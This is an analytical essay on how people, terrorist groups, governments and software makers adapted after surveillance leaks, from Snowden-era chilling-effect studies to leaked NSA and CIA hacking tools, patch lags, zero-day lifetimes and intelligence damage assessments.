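People can respond to surveillance by reading and searching less about subjects that might attract attention. This is usually called a chilling effect, and it leaves the watcher with less to collect. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for this effect on Wikipedia. He counted monthly views of 48 English articles from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in total. The articles matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He also asked 415 people online to rate the topics, and they said they would be somewhat more likely to avoid them if they knew the government was watching.

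Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after + *d* × months since June 2013

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the monthly growth before the disclosures. The term "after" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so *c* measures the sudden jump or fall. The change in monthly growth is *d*.

The sudden fall was 995,085 views, about a third of the May total. Fighting in Gaza had sent huge numbers of people to the article on Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014, and when Penney excluded that article, the fall shrank to 693,617 views, or 24%. The trend also reversed, from growth of about 41,000 views a month to a decline of about 26,000 a month.

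Some of this fall had nothing to do with terrorism, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% at the same point. That leaves around ten percentage points. Penney therefore compared the 30 articles that raters found most sensitive with articles on less worrying subjects. Views of the sensitive group fell by 26%. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge", fell by only 2%, but views of a refined set of articles on domestic security agencies fell by 19%. Penney calls the 19% fall statistically insignificant, although his table gives a p-value of 0.010, which most researchers would call significant. It was no longer significant once he corrected for how each month's figure tends to resemble the previous one. The sensitive group's fall remained significant after the same correction.

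The study later became evidence in court when Wikipedia's parent organisation sued the NSA, with Penney as its expert. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to answer him. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, points out that views of the 48 articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the Snowden disclosures. Readers had apparently rushed to articles such as "car bomb" and "improvised explosive device" after the Boston Marathon bombing on 15 April. If a model allows only one break, in June, the end of that rush can look like a response to the NSA revelations. Salzberg also notes that Wikipedia traffic dips in the summer, when students are away.

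Penney's counts of article views also left out mobile phones. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises his care with methods but makes the same point. Salzberg estimates that mobile views grew from about 12% of the total in January 2012 to 32% in August 2014. An article with a steady readership would have lost nearly a quarter of its desktop views over that time. This gradual shift can't explain a sudden fall in June, but it could account for much of the decline that followed. Salzberg made a rough correction for mobile use, extended the data to 2018 and found no lasting decline.

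Penney was working for the side that wanted to show an effect, and Salzberg for its opponents, but the April peak is visible in the data regardless of who points it out. There may have been a real drop in June, but ten percentage points looks more like an upper limit than a best estimate, and the case for a permanent change is weak.

Marthews and Tucker did a similar study of Google searches, using weekly figures from 2013 for 282 search terms in 11 countries. The terms came from the same government list, a list of embarrassing topics and Google's most popular searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on measures such as how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government. After the disclosures, Google's search index for the high-risk terms fell by roughly 10%. Penney gives their result as 5%, and the estimate seems to have changed as they revised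 the paper. Salzberg says that a 2017 version includes an analysis with more controls, in which the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) discussed an early version of Marthews and Tucker's paper, in which the decline was small and appeared only in the United States. By April 2015 Marthews and Tucker were reporting a decline across countries. StatsChat also called press reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration. Google supplies search volume only as an index from 0 to 100, so Marthews and Tucker couldn't say how many searches had disappeared.

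In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Preibusch (2015) studied whether people learned to protect themselves, rather than whether they avoided certain subjects. He used data on American users from Microsoft's Bing and other sources to compare the three weeks before 6 June 2013 with the 30 weeks after it. The share of people searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. By comparison, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 percentage points in a day when Prince George was born that July. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23% but were back to normal by the second week, and views of its article on surveillance were back to normal by the fifth. Press interest lasted longer. Thirty weeks on, the daily share of new web documents that mentioned Snowden was 18 times what it had been on 6 June.

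Preibusch also looked at Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which site by passing traffic through several relays. American use rose by up to 10%, or 15,000 people at most, and only in the third to fifth weeks after the disclosures. Marthews and Tucker mention a much bigger increase worldwide, from under one million daily users to just over five million during the summer and autumn of 2013. Preibusch attributes the September surge to criminals misusing the network rather than to the NSA revelations. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, also grew quickly, but at the end of 2013 it had only 0.4% of Google's traffic.

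Surveys suggest a larger change. In WFDD's *Most Americans' Behavior Unchanged After Snowden Revelations, Study Finds*, Mary Madden of the Pew Research Center says that 87% of American adults knew about the monitoring programmes, and that a third of those had taken at least one step to hide their information. Most steps were modest, such as changing social media privacy settings, which 17% said they had done. People may exaggerate their caution, and few of these steps would have hindered the NSA.

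### Jihadist groups

The NSA publicly justified these programmes mainly as a way to fight terrorism, so terrorists' behaviour matters more than that of the average Bing user. Two American companies that monitor jihadist websites studied that behaviour in 2014 and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Supporters of al-Qaeda had used an encryption program called Mujahideen Secrets since 2007. Recorded Future, a company whose investors included the CIA's venture capital fund, found that the Global Islamic Media Front, the Islamic State of Iraq and Syria (ISIS) and al-Qaeda's Al-Fajr Technical Committee each released a new encryption tool in the three to five months after the first disclosures. The Global Islamic Media Front's tool was for mobile phones. Recorded Future concluded that the leaks had quickened the pace of innovation.

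Flashpoint's *Measuring the Impact of the Snowden Leaks on the Use of Encryption by Online Jihadists*, published that September, examined discussion on jihadist forums and the encryption methods inside the programs. It found that the methods had not changed much. Forum discussion of encryption rose more when a new jihadist program came out than after the disclosures in June 2013. Flashpoint also stressed that these users had known for years that governments were trying to monitor them. The Global Islamic Media Front had released a plug-in for encrypted chat in February 2013, four months before the first story.

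The two companies were measuring different things, so both can be right. New programs can appear without any change in their underlying mathematics or in how many people care about them. Three releases in six months looks like an acceleration after so few in the previous six years, but three is a small number, and there were other reasons for the releases. ISIS had expanded from Iraq into Syria in April 2013 and was falling out with al-Qaeda, so it would have wanted its own software. Smartphones were spreading, and the Front's mobile program was a natural next step after its chat plug-in. Good software also takes time to write, so it is doubtful that the earliest of the three began as a response to Snowden.

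Neither company could see how many people used the programs, or whether important operatives did. American officials said that terrorists had changed how they communicated, but kept most of the evidence secret. The question also mattered less after 2014, because jihadists no longer needed their own software once ordinary messaging apps offered strong encryption.

### Governments

Several governments announced changes, although some had wanted to make them anyway. In July 2013 the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* reported that the Federal Guard Service, which protects the country's leaders and their communications, was buying 20 electric typewriters. A source at the service connected the decision with Snowden and with a *Guardian* story that the NSA had tried to eavesdrop on Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, at a London summit in 2009. If the source was right, the service reacted in about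 a month. But some Russian agencies had never stopped using typewriters for their most secret papers. A year later Russia passed a law, which took effect in September 2015, requiring companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country. Politicians cited American spying as a reason for the law, but it also made the data easier for Russia's own security services to reach.

China cut back on American equipment. According to Reuters, a central government purchasing list had 60 products from Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, in 2012 and none by late 2014. Apple and the security company McAfee were also dropped. Snowden's documents gave China good reasons to worry, since they described American hacking of Chinese networks. However, Beijing had been trying for years to replace foreign technology with its own, and in October 2012 a committee of the US Congress had told American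 companies to avoid Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese competitors of Cisco. China might have removed Cisco in return even if Snowden had leaked nothing.

Germany learned in October 2013 that the NSA had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. In June 2014 its interior ministry said it would end Verizon's contract to carry some government traffic and switch to Deutsche Telekom, citing the relationship between American companies and intelligence agencies as one reason. The decision was a specific response to the June 2013 stories, which had featured Verizon prominently, but it took a year to announce and longer to carry out.

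Brazil's government quickly ordered a change in its own communications. A television programme reported on 1 September 2013 that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff, and on 4 November she signed a decree requiring federal communications to use networks and email run by state bodies. Agencies had trouble complying, and a later government revoked the decree in December 2018. Brazil also promoted a new undersea cable to Portugal that would avoid the United States. Its state telecommunications company had been discussing such a cable before the disclosures, and the cable opened in 2021. A cable that avoids the United States can still be tapped, as the United States showed when it tapped a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk.

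Most of these measures concern who supplies the equipment or where data is stored. They are easy to date because governments wanted people to notice them. If Russia or China also changed the ciphers on its military networks, it would have had good reason to keep the change secret.

### Why targets who did nothing became harder to watch

A state that wants to hide a missile from a satellite has to do the work itself, but internet users share cables, servers and software, and whoever runs these can change them for everyone at once.

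Suppose an agency reads the email of 1,000 people by tapping a link inside one company's network. If each target had to install encryption and only 50 did, the agency could still read the email of the other 950. If the company encrypts the link, the agency can't read anyone's email from the tap. This protects even targets who have never heard of the tap, and the company doesn't need to know who they are.

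An NSA document that *The Washington Post* published in October 2013 suggests how much a provider's choice to use HTTPS by default could matter. On one day in 2012, the agency collected 444,743 email address books from Yahoo, which did not use HTTPS by default, and 33,697 from Gmail, which did. Other differences, such as the routes the traffic took, may explain part of this 13-fold gap, but it is unlikely that Gmail's users were that much more careful than Yahoo's.

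One of the NSA slides that *The Guardian* published on 31 July 2013 showed Wikipedia's logo among the sites whose traffic the agency could search. Four weeks later, Wikipedia began using HTTPS for everyone who logged in, bringing forward a change it had already planned, and it extended HTTPS to all readers in June 2015. After that, someone tapping a cable could see that a person was visiting Wikipedia but could no longer read the article's name directly from the traffic. The people in Penney's study who had kept reading about dirty bombs got this protection without changing anything.

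A leak leads companies to fix the weakness it reveals only when the disclosure is public. If a spy had sold the MUSCULAR slides to Moscow, Russian officials could have kept their secrets out of Gmail, and Google would have gone on sending everyone else's mail unencrypted between its data centers. Because the slides were published, the engineers who could fix the problem learned about it, and so did their customers. Marthews and Tucker cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 56% of members outside the United States said they were less likely to use an American cloud service after the disclosures. Google and Yahoo had money at stake, whatever they thought about the NSA's targets.

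WhatsApp's encryption hides what people write, but the company can still see who messages whom and when, and an agency can try to break into the phone itself. Google's encrypted links had no effect on PRISM, because Google still holds the keys to most of what its users store and must answer legal orders. The American government estimates that the number of foreign targets under the law behind PRISM rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024.

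## How fast are leaked state hacking tools patched and reused?

Google stopped the MUSCULAR tap for all its users by encrypting its own links. When a state's hacking tool leaks, a software company can respond similarly by patching the flaw it exploits. Microsoft once released such a patch a month before the tool became public, but the owners of Windows computers still had to install it, and two years later more than a million machines lacked it.

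An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain access. It is called a zero-day while the software's maker doesn't know of the flaw. A patch is the maker's fix for the flaw.

A leaked exploit stops working on every machine that has been patched against it, whereas the KH-11 satellite's camera still worked after its manual leaked, although Soviet troops could shut their silo doors when it passed over. The manual also did not give the Soviet Union a KH-11 of its own, but anyone who gets a leaked exploit can copy it for free and use it, even against the country that wrote it.

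The watched party also usually can't adapt alone, because the software's maker has to write a patch before the owner of each device can install it. Adapting can therefore take a careful target very little time and a careless one several years.

### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a team of hackers widely believed to belong to the NSA. The security writer Schneier dated the theft to 2013 in *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak*. The files were mostly for breaking into particular routers and firewalls.

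The group offered the rest to the highest bidder, without much success. Symantec's *Equation*, a Q&A from the time, reports 63 payments totaling about $1,023. Cisco responded quickly to the leak. It confirmed within four days that one of the published exploits used a flaw it hadn't known about, and it began releasing patches a week later. But if Schneier's date is right, whoever took the files could have used that exploit for about three years before Cisco heard of it.

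The best-known tool, EternalBlue, broke into Windows computers. It came out in the group's last large release, in April 2017.

| Date | Event | Days since previous event | Days since Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | Shadow Brokers' first release | – | −213 |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft patches the EternalBlue flaw | 213 | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | 31 |
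| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry outbreak | 28 | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya outbreak | 46 | 105 |

The patch came first because the NSA apparently warned Microsoft. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told the company about the flaw after learning that the tool had been stolen. The CIA had no reason to help Soviet troops hide from the KH-11, but the NSA had a reason to help Windows users because they included American hospitals, banks and government offices. Once someone else had the exploit, the NSA could protect them only by giving up its own access to everyone who installed the patch.

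WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, and it spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya, which started in Ukraine and destroyed data at companies around the world. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack at billions of dollars.

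The patch would have stopped most of WannaCry. It gave less protection against NotPetya, which could also spread using passwords collected from infected machines. One unpatched computer in an office could therefore endanger patched ones.

### The first patch and the last

Internet scans give some idea of how slowly the patch spread. The April release also included DoublePulsar, a program that leaves a hidden way back into a computer after a break-in. BinaryEdge, an internet-scanning company, found signs of it on 106,410 machines on 21 April 2017, a week after the leak, and on 183,107 three days later. Microsoft doubted these counts, but even if they were several times too high, many people had started using the NSA's tools within ten days of getting them.

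WannaCry then infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Nearly all of them ran Windows 7, according to the security company Kaspersky, so their owners could have installed the March patch. Owners of Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014, had no public patch until the day after the attack began. In England the outbreak disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run public hospitals and other health services. The National Audit Office found that the health service's technology agency had told trusts in both March and April to patch their systems.

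The WannaCry outbreak prompted many people to update, but not everyone. In December 2018 Kryptos Logic, which ran the web address WannaCry checked before locking files, recorded contacts from more than 630,000 internet addresses in one week. In May 2019 *TechCrunch* reported, using data from the search engine Shodan, that up to 1.7 million internet-connected machines were still vulnerable to the leaked exploits.

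These counts are rough because a whole office may share one address and a single laptop may appear under several. The scans also miss computers behind a firewall, where most office machines are.

Scan counts are an even poorer guide to what the NSA lost. A scan counts a foreign ministry's mail server and a shop's neglected cash register as one machine each, but an intelligence agency cares far more about the server. Important targets tend to have staff who install patches, so within the first weeks the agency probably lost access to many of the machines it most wanted, while criminals didn't mind which machines were still vulnerable.

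### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017, a week before Microsoft's patch, WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The first batch had 8,761 documents and files. Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had worked on the tools, had copied them in spring 2016. A court sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024 for this and other crimes.

The CIA didn't know about the theft until WikiLeaks published the material almost a year later. An internal CIA report from October 2017 conceded that the agency might still not have known if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead. Because the leak was public, the CIA at least knew from then on that it could no longer trust its tools. Press leaks generally give agencies this kind of warning.

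Cisco's engineers searched the leaked documents for anything about their products. On 17 March, ten days after the leak, they warned that a flaw affected 318 models of network equipment, most of them switches, and told customers to turn off the feature that contained it. Cisco released a patch on 8 May, two months after the leak. Apple said at once that it had already fixed many of the flaws described in the documents.

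WikiLeaks described many of the tools but at first held back most of the code, which is probably why nothing like WannaCry followed. A software maker can learn roughly where to look from a description of an exploit, but a criminal who wants to use the exploit still has to find the flaw and write the code.

The documents also helped people find out what the CIA had already done. In April 2017 researchers at Symantec matched the documents to the tools of a hacking group the company had been following for three years, and linked the group to break-ins at 40 targets in 16 countries. A company with good records of its network traffic can often tell whether an intruder was there, while a country that learns of a spy satellite can't find out what it has already photographed.

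### Copies made before the leak

An exploit has to reach the target's network to work, so a watchful target can copy it. At least two Chinese hacking groups had Equation Group tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything.

Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a group of the same name that had spied mainly on American organisations since at least 2009. On 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released DoublePulsar, the group used a variant of the tool against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The variant supported newer versions of Windows than the leaked one, so Buckeye must have got it elsewhere.

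Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic it captured, perhaps during an Equation Group attack. Given the technical evidence, Symantec considers a badly secured Equation Group server or a disloyal insider less likely to be the source. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's program for managing its tools, which suggests Buckeye had only a few of them. That fits with capturing an attack, since an attacker sends only the tools the attack needs.

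Buckeye delivered the variant with its own exploit, which relied on two flaws then unknown to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed one in March 2017, in the same set of patches that covered EternalBlue. Symantec found the other and reported it in September 2018, and Microsoft fixed it on 12 March 2019, almost three years after the attack in Hong Kong. Symantec saw the exploit in use until at least September 2018, presumably against machines without the 2017 patch, although Buckeye seemed to have disappeared in mid-2017. Someone was still working on the exploit's code eleven days after the second patch.

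The other group, APT31, copied an Equation Group exploit for taking full control of a Windows machine after breaking in. Check Point's *Jian* dates the original to 2013 at the latest, the copy to 2014 and the copy's first known use to 2015. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, after security staff at the American defence company Lockheed Martin caught the copy and reported it. Check Point saw their report as a hint that APT31 had used the tool against an American target. A source told The Hacker News (2021) that Lockheed Martin's researchers had found the flaw on a third party's network.

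Check Point doesn't know how APT31 got the exploit. APT31 may have caught the Equation Group attacking a Chinese network or someone else's, or it may have broken into the Equation Group's equipment.

In both cases the flaw could be patched, a countermeasure that satellite photographs don't allow. China's hackers had learned of an American tool and could have told Microsoft, whose patch would have protected every Chinese computer that installed it. They kept quiet and used the tool themselves. They may also have taught Chinese agencies to detect it, but there is no public evidence either way. If they did not, China left its own computers open to the NSA for about three years so that its hackers could keep using the tool.

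These cases also make it doubtful that the lag should be counted from the Shadow Brokers' release. For Jian, the lag is seven months if counted from the first release in August 2016, but at least two years and two months if counted from the copying in 2014.

### How long a zero-day lasts

A patch after a leak doesn't show that the exploit would have kept working without the leak, because someone else might have found the flaw anyway. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated how often others find the same flaw. They used data from a private source on more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016.

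On average, an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years between discovery and public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that predicted how long it would last. In a typical stockpile, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. By this estimate, the NSA could easily have kept EternalBlue secret for several more years if nobody had stolen it.

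In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr and colleagues at Harvard studied more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that researchers found 15% to 20% of them at least twice within a year. An agency with 100 zero-days would lose about six a year to rediscovery by RAND's estimate, and up to 20 by Harvard's.

The gap matters for policy because it is easier to justify keeping a flaw secret if nobody else is likely to find it. Both estimates have weaknesses. RAND could compare its private exploits only with public disclosures, so it missed flaws that rival states had found and kept. The Harvard sample came largely from products that many researchers were paid to examine, which makes duplicates more likely. Neither study measured the kind of copying that Buckeye and APT31 seem to have done. Frequent use of an exploit gives targets more chances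 to detect it, but an agency that saves an exploit may lose it if someone else finds the flaw first. Researchers have also modelled this trade-off formally.

Attackers have meanwhile become much faster at using flaws after disclosure. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Its 2026 report gives an average of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that the first known attack came a week before the patch on average. A negative average must include zero-days, so this figure may not be strictly comparable with the older ones. VulnCheck, which catalogues flaws that attackers have used, found that about 32% of the flaws it added in the first half of 2025 had been attacked on or before the day of disclosure.

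The WannaCry attackers used EternalBlue 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. That was quite ordinary for the time, but it would be slow now.

AI tools are making the work even faster. A skilled programmer can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixed, but writing a working exploit used to take days or weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had built exploits for some patched Linux flaws in under a day each, for less than $2,000. The model also found many zero-days, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

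Mandiant's average had already dropped to five days in 2023, before AI could do this sort of work, so AI can't have caused most of the decline. AI may have a bigger effect on the lifetimes that RAND measured. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that people had to find by hand, and their figure of 6.9 years now describes the past. If software makers search their own code with the same AI models, a state's stockpile of flaws could shrink quickly without any leak, though this wouldn't protect phone owners who ignore updates.

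### The manager who sold exploits to Russia

Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that finds software flaws and develops exploits. According to Lawfare, he had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. From 2022 he stole his employer's exploits and sold them to a Russian broker.

He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, over three years he took eight exploit components meant only for the US government and selected allies. The broker promised him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and the court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million.

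The broker paid less for the tools than they were worth. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer* that Williams told the FBI that just two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million. The court later ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million.

His written contracts with the broker also provided for regular payments for further support. An exploit loses value as patches arrive, so a buyer would want help keeping it working. The Russian broker seems to have wanted ongoing updates, unlike the Soviet Union, which bought a single fixed copy of the KH-11 manual from Kampiles.

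The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, the day Williams was sentenced. MeriTalk reported that, according to the Treasury, Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", which the Treasury didn't name. The Justice Department hasn't said which exploits Williams sold, so outsiders can't look up when the software makers fixed the flaws. The adaptation lag may have been anything from days to years. For some of that time, Russia may have been able to defend its own devices against the tools while using them against others.

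### Coruna

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Coruna* (2026), an analysis of a kit for breaking into iPhones. The kit's developers seem to have called it Coruna. It contained 23 exploits and worked on versions of iOS released from September 2019 to December 2023.

Google saw three parties use the kit in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it in highly targeted operations. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group put it on compromised Ukrainian websites to attack selected visitors. By the end of the year, a Chinese criminal group was using the whole kit on many fake finance websites to attack any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone and steal cryptocurrency. Some comments in the code the group added looked to Google as if a language model had written them.

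None of these groups seems to have needed a zero-day. The exploit that Google recovered in February 2025 used a flaw that Apple had patched thirteen months earlier, in January 2024. Google doesn't know how the kit spread, but thinks there is an active market in second-hand exploits. Slow updating would explain why anyone pays for them, since an exploit that no longer works on a diplomat's phone can still be used to steal cryptocurrency from the many people who haven't updated theirs.

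The kit's origin is uncertain. Google doesn't name a country but notes that the developers wrote extensive documentation in native English. The phone security company iVerify says in its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) that a state almost certainly built the kit, "very likely the United States", and that someone then leaked or stole it. Rocky Cole, an iVerify co-founder, was more cautious in Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026), calling an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet".

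In June 2023 the Russian company Kaspersky revealed that someone had been spying on the iPhones of dozens of its employees. It had noticed strange traffic on its office Wi-Fi and named the campaign Operation Triangulation. Russian officials accused the NSA. When Google first described Coruna, Kaspersky thought the evidence too thin to connect it to Triangulation, since different people can exploit the same flaw. After comparing the code, Kaspersky (2026) concluded that Coruna was an updated version of the Triangulation framework and that the same author had written the central exploits in both.

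This makes an American origin more likely only if the Russian accusation is true, and Russia has published little to support it. The Williams case doesn't settle the question either, because nobody has said officially what he sold. The United States probably built at least part of Coruna, but the public evidence is circumstantial.

Kaspersky's comparison better shows how a watcher adapts. Apple patched the first of the Triangulation flaws about three weeks after Kaspersky went public. The developers then added a check for the test version of iOS in which Apple had fixed the flaws, wrote two new exploits and added support for processors that Apple released that autumn. The kit worked on iOS versions up to December 2023. The developers therefore lost some exploits to the compromise and the patches, but they kept the framework and had replacements within perhaps half a year, far less time than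 the United States would have needed to replace a KH-11 satellite.

Publicity also helped the criminals. In March 2026 researchers disclosed a second iPhone kit, DarkSword, which works on some later versions of iOS. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that within a week a newer version was on the code-sharing site GitHub, where any criminal could adapt it. In one case, an iPhone's infection began when an ad loaded as its owner scrolled through Instagram.

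By the autumn, criminals were spreading both kits widely. *DeadTag* (Helme, 2026) describes one operation that bought expired web domains that old advertising and analytics tags still pointed to. According to Pogorelec, thousands of websites were loading code from more than 660 such domains, and together those sites had an estimated 135 million visits a month. Nobody has reported how many phones were infected. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) traces a separate operation that bought ordinary online advertisements. Between May and November, the operation used more than 480 domains and targeted people in over 47 countries.

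WhatsApp announced on 30 November that people with vulnerable iPhones would have to update iOS to keep using the service. According to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026), the attacks behind the decision probably involved Coruna and DarkSword, though WhatsApp didn't name them. Almost three years before the announcement, Apple had patched the Coruna flaw that Google recovered in February 2025. Apple's reminders hadn't persuaded everyone to install the update, but few people will stop using WhatsApp to avoid updating.

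## How do agencies judge the damage from a compromise?

The NSA hasn't said how much intelligence it lost when Windows users installed the patch against EternalBlue. If it followed the usual American procedure, it estimated the loss in a damage assessment. Assessors can often find out which documents a spy or leaker took, but they have much more trouble learning how the watched party responded. The public parts of their reports on the largest recent leaks deal mostly with harm that might happen. Officials and politicians have sometimes talked about that harm as if it had already happened.

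### From missing documents to lost intelligence

Assessors first try to establish what the spy or leaker took. Computer logs may show which files someone opened or copied, but when a spy has sold what he remembers, they have to ask him. After a jury convicted Ronald Pelton in 1986, interviewers questioned him from July to December about what he had told the KGB. He lied until they confronted him with polygraph results. They also tried something close to hypnosis to improve his memory.

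Agencies then try to establish what the adversary received, and sometimes they find direct evidence. When American forces raided Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan in 2011, they found a letter asking a subordinate to collect the military documents that WikiLeaks had published. They also found the subordinate's reply, which contained information from the documents, as the federal prosecutor Gordon Kromberg describes in *Declaration in Support of Request for Extradition of Julian Paul Assange* (2020).

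An adversary may make little use of a secret it receives. The KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko said that thousands of people in Moscow had worked on the naval cipher material from John Walker's spy ring and had decrypted over a million messages. But in 1994, a Russian who said he had run that work told the Americans that he had only 25 people and that they produced little each day. So even if the assessors were sure what Walker had sold, they could still misjudge the damage by a very large factor.

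The agency then assesses the target's countermeasures, the intelligence lost because of them and the cost of replacing it. If a target abandons one radio network, the agency may lose little if an informer can report the same conversations. Without a substitute, it has to build something new, as the United States did when it rebuilt an airfield in Alaska after Soviet launch crews shortened their countdowns.

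The formal American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 732, *Damage Assessments*, issued in June 2014 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Agencies must assess the damage whenever a known or suspected disclosure of classified intelligence may harm national security. If the secrets came from one agency and affect only that agency, its head runs the assessment. Otherwise, several agencies conduct it together, and all of them check the draft for factual accuracy.

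Each assessment has to cover ten items, including what leaked and how, how long the leak lasted, any foreign involvement, the security weaknesses behind it and the chance that the material will spread further. The most relevant item here is an estimate of "actual or potential damage", which assessors can provide without showing that anyone has adapted. None of the ten items specifically requires the date of a countermeasure, a comparison with what would have happened anyway, or the price of a replacement. ODNI wrote the rules mainly to help agencies limit the harm and prevent the next leak, and an estimate of potential damage may be enough for those purposes.

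### Counting intercepts before and after

When assessors see that a target has stopped using a channel, the leak may be the reason. But the target may already have been moving to another channel, may have learned the same secret from a second spy, or may have been frightened by something else, as bin Laden probably was by the missile strikes of August 1998. The CIA allowed for this uncertainty in the title of a July 2016 memorandum to Congress, which refers to "Decreased Collection Possibly Caused by Unauthorized Disclosures". The House Intelligence Committee lists the memorandum in a footnote.

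When an agency loses a source after a leak, it often also loses the evidence that would show whether the leak was the cause. A commander might stop calling on a tapped line because he read about the tap, bought a new phone, or died. Unless he gave his reason on the line before he stopped, the agency may not know which, because it has lost its best means of finding out.

An invented example shows how much a simple count can mislead. An agency intercepts radio messages from two rebel brigades that have both been gradually switching to couriers. At the end of March, a clerk sells the northern brigade a description of the antenna that picks up its messages. The southern brigade never hears about it.

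| Month | Messages intercepted, northern brigade | Messages intercepted, southern brigade |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 500 |
| February | 900 | 450 |
| March | 800 | 400 |
| April | 600 | 350 |
| May | 500 | 300 |
| June | 400 | 250 |

The northern brigade's average fell from 900 messages a month before the sale to 500 after it. An assessor who looks only at that brigade would report a loss of 400 messages a month, or 44%.

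But the southern brigade's average also fell by a third, from 450 to 300. If the northern brigade's had fallen by the same proportion, the agency would have intercepted 600 messages a month (900 × 300 ÷ 450). It actually intercepted 500, so the betrayal reduced interceptions by about 100 a month, a quarter of the 400 estimated from the before-and-after comparison.

This correction works only if the two brigades' traffic would otherwise have declined at the same rate and the southern brigade didn't know about the sale. The first three months give some support for the first condition, since each brigade's traffic fell every month by a tenth of its January level. If the clerk had put the description on the internet, both brigades might have reacted. The assessor would then have mistaken part of the southern brigade's reaction for the normal decline, and the estimate would have been too low.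 Public leaks are harder to assess in this respect than secret sales, because they may leave nobody unaffected to compare with.

Message counts can also hide damage. If the northern brigade had kept transmitting but filled its messages with lies, the table would show no loss. Counts also ignore how valuable each message was, and the 100 missing messages might have been the only ones worth reading.

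Agencies may make comparisons like this in secret, but the public parts of the American reviews of the Manning and Snowden leaks contain none.

### The Manning disclosures

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. The documents exposed informants and military tactics more than technical collection methods. The case is still useful because much evidence about it came out later, some of it under oath.

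WikiLeaks published the Afghan war reports in July. Within two days, according to HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names*, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Brigadier General Robert Carr to set up a review. At about the same time, Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange might have the blood of a soldier or an Afghan family on his hands.

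More than 20 agencies helped check over 740,000 pages line by line, and the task force finished a 107-page report in June 2011. On the Iraq reports and the cables, the task force was highly confident only that the leaks would have no direct personal impact on American leaders in Iraq. It expected the leak of the Afghan reports to have no significant impact on American operations, but thought it could seriously harm informants and intelligence collection. BuzzFeed News, which obtained a copy through a lawsuit, overstated these findings when it said the report found no real harm to American interests. Censors had blacked out more than half of the report.

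At Manning's trial in 2013, Carr testified that he knew of nobody named in the reports who had died because of them. The Taliban had claimed to have killed an informant named in the reports, but Courthouse News reported that the man's name wasn't in the leaked files. According to Reason's *Retired General at Manning Trial*, Carr also said the leak had revealed tactics, strained relations with some allies and led some Afghans to stop cooperating.

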